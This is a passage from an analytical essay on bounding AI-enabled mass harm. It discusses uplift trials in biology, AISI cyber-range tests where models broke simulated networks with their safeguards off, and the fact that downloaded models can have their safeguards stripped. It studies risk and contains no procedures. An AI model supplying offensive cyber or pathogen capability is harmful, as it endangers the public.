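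Motives can change too. No attack on the scale of 9/11 has followed in the 25 years since, which is described on RUSI's website as a mystery. If much of the explanation is that few people want to cause mass casualties, the lack of such attacks is weak evidence of how successful an attempt with AI would be.

A count of failed attempts would be more informative. If 30 independent attempts at some attack had all failed, the chance of success per attempt would be below about 10%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/T bound. Some attempts become public. CBS News reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A record of completed attacks would omit such cases. But the bound requires independent attempts, and attackers learn from their failures. It would also hold only for attempts under the same safeguards, and anyone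 who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

Unreported incidents loosen the bound, which has to be divided by the fraction of events that become known. With a four-month doubling time and a quarter of events reported, it rises from 6 to 25 a year. People would certainly notice a mass-casualty attack but might not notice that AI had contributed to it. Jackson and colleagues say that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it. The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters much less here, since it concerns only harms that could leave nobody to keep the record.

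Researchers could create something closer to a dated boulder by leaving decoy networks online, keeping the software unchanged and recording every break-in. They would then know the breaking point and exposure time, and monthly counts would show how fast attacks on weak networks were growing. Decoys would be less useful for studying rare, careful attackers, who might recognise them or have no interest in them.

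### Physical limits that are too high to matter

A physical limit on AI-enabled harm would hold whatever the survival record showed, just as the strength of rock limits shaking even where no strong earthquake has occurred. AI models need electricity and processors, for example, and laboratory cultures need time to grow. But published figures suggest that these limits are far too high to protect anyone.

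Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in tests that AISI published on 1 December 2026. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168.

One copy of the model running all year could therefore make about 570 such attacks, and $10 million would pay for about 60,000. If a real attack cost a hundred times as much, the same budget would still cover about 600. Price alone would limit an attacker with $1 million to ten attempts only if each cost $100,000, or 600 times the median. The price has been falling. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

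A physical limit would be set by the world's total computing capacity, not by these prices, and it would be higher than any single attacker could afford. Computing power matters more for tasks that models can barely do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used on a task, with no plateau so far. If one improvement takes a tenfold increase in computing, the next improvement of the same size takes another tenfold increase. A cap on computing would restrain an attacker whose model was narrowly failing, but not one whose model already succeeds for $168.

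Laboratory work has a firmer minimum duration. In a 2026 study, novices had eight weeks for tasks that model the production of a virus. Eight weeks was the study's length, not a biological minimum, but if every attempt took that long, one laboratory could make six or seven attempts a year, and a hundred laboratories about 650. Such a limit restricts the number of attempts but not the size of the harm, and a single success with a pathogen that spreads from person to person could still cause widespread harm.

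### Novices in a biology laboratory

Practical limits are obstacles that stop people from doing harm that physics allows. In biology, the one experts cite most often is laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

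Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI removes this obstacle. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five laboratory tasks.

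Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the workflow. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial can't exclude a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

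Other results suggest some benefit from AI. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference could be chance (P = 0.059). They also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Like a standing rock, the trial is evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a moderate one.

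Five members of the internet-only group completed the core tasks without AI, so the obstacle is not absolute. However, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate steps into one continuous process.

How long the limit lasts depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill that comes only with practice, better models may not help much. But a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and developers can reduce such errors. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, made the same point to the Hindustan Times.

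The newspaper also reports scores on a test of 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. Experts averaged 22%, novices using AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55 to 61%. With practice or better software, novices using AI might close the gap between their scores and the models' scores, even if the models don't improve.

Official statements have sometimes claimed more than the trial supports. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, stated that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The trial's cell-culture result fits that claim weakly, and its result for the core workflow doesn't support it.

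The trial's results are also becoming outdated, because it used models from mid-2025 and no similar trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found newer models better at answering biology questions, but that they still have trouble designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The practical limit in biology has probably weakened, but nobody has measured by how much.

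### Simulated networks that models learned to break

Practical limits have fallen much faster in computer security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65%, but a single success was enough to show that the attack was possible. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

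The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted route for an attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the prediction was wrong. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

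The survival formula can be used in reverse here, to put a lower bound on a model's chance of success. If that chance were below 78% per run, the model would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. This network's weakness to this model is better known than the toppling strength of most balanced rocks.

The result is weaker evidence about real companies. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The models' safeguards were off, and no security team watched the network. Help Net Security reports that AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and that few organisations still run a network without any cloud services. The NCSC's Peter Haigh says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the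 result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also says that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks.

The two fields differ partly in speed. A model attacking a network gets feedback within seconds and can easily retry a failed step, while a novice growing cells may wait days to find a mistake. Comparing the two success rates directly would be misleading, because the biology trial measured people helped by models and AISI tested models acting alone.

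### How long practical limits might last

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly through society because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. If they are right, a test showing that an AI has some ability is weak evidence of how soon anyone will use that ability, for good or harm. Their argument fits the NCSC's observation that recent AI-assisted attacks used only familiar weaknesses, and the biology trial, in which people with access to strong models failed to get the best results from them.

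Their argument applies less well to attackers than to hospitals or banks, because a criminal group needs no regulator's approval and can tolerate a tool that fails half the time. Slow diffusion can also make things worse, because defenders are often large organisations that update their systems slowly. If attackers adopt a new ability in months and defenders take years, the defenders are vulnerable in the meantime.

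People who expect the bottlenecks to fall can point out that restricting access delays the spread of an ability only briefly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's comparison of the leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the lag stayed the same, anyone could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. That is far from certain, and AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

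The evidence suggests that practical limits are real but temporary, and that they don't last as long in software as in the laboratory. An analyst could include such a limit in a hazard estimate for a given year by using a logic tree, with one branch where the limit still holds and one where it has gone. Suppose a limit keeps the rate of some harm at 0.01 a year, and the rate would be 0.1 without it. If there is a 30% chance that the limit will have gone by next year, the mean rate for that year is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.037. The branch without the limit contributes 81% of that mean, so the estimate depends mostly on the chance that the limit fails. An analyst can't learn that chance from a record of the limit's past success.
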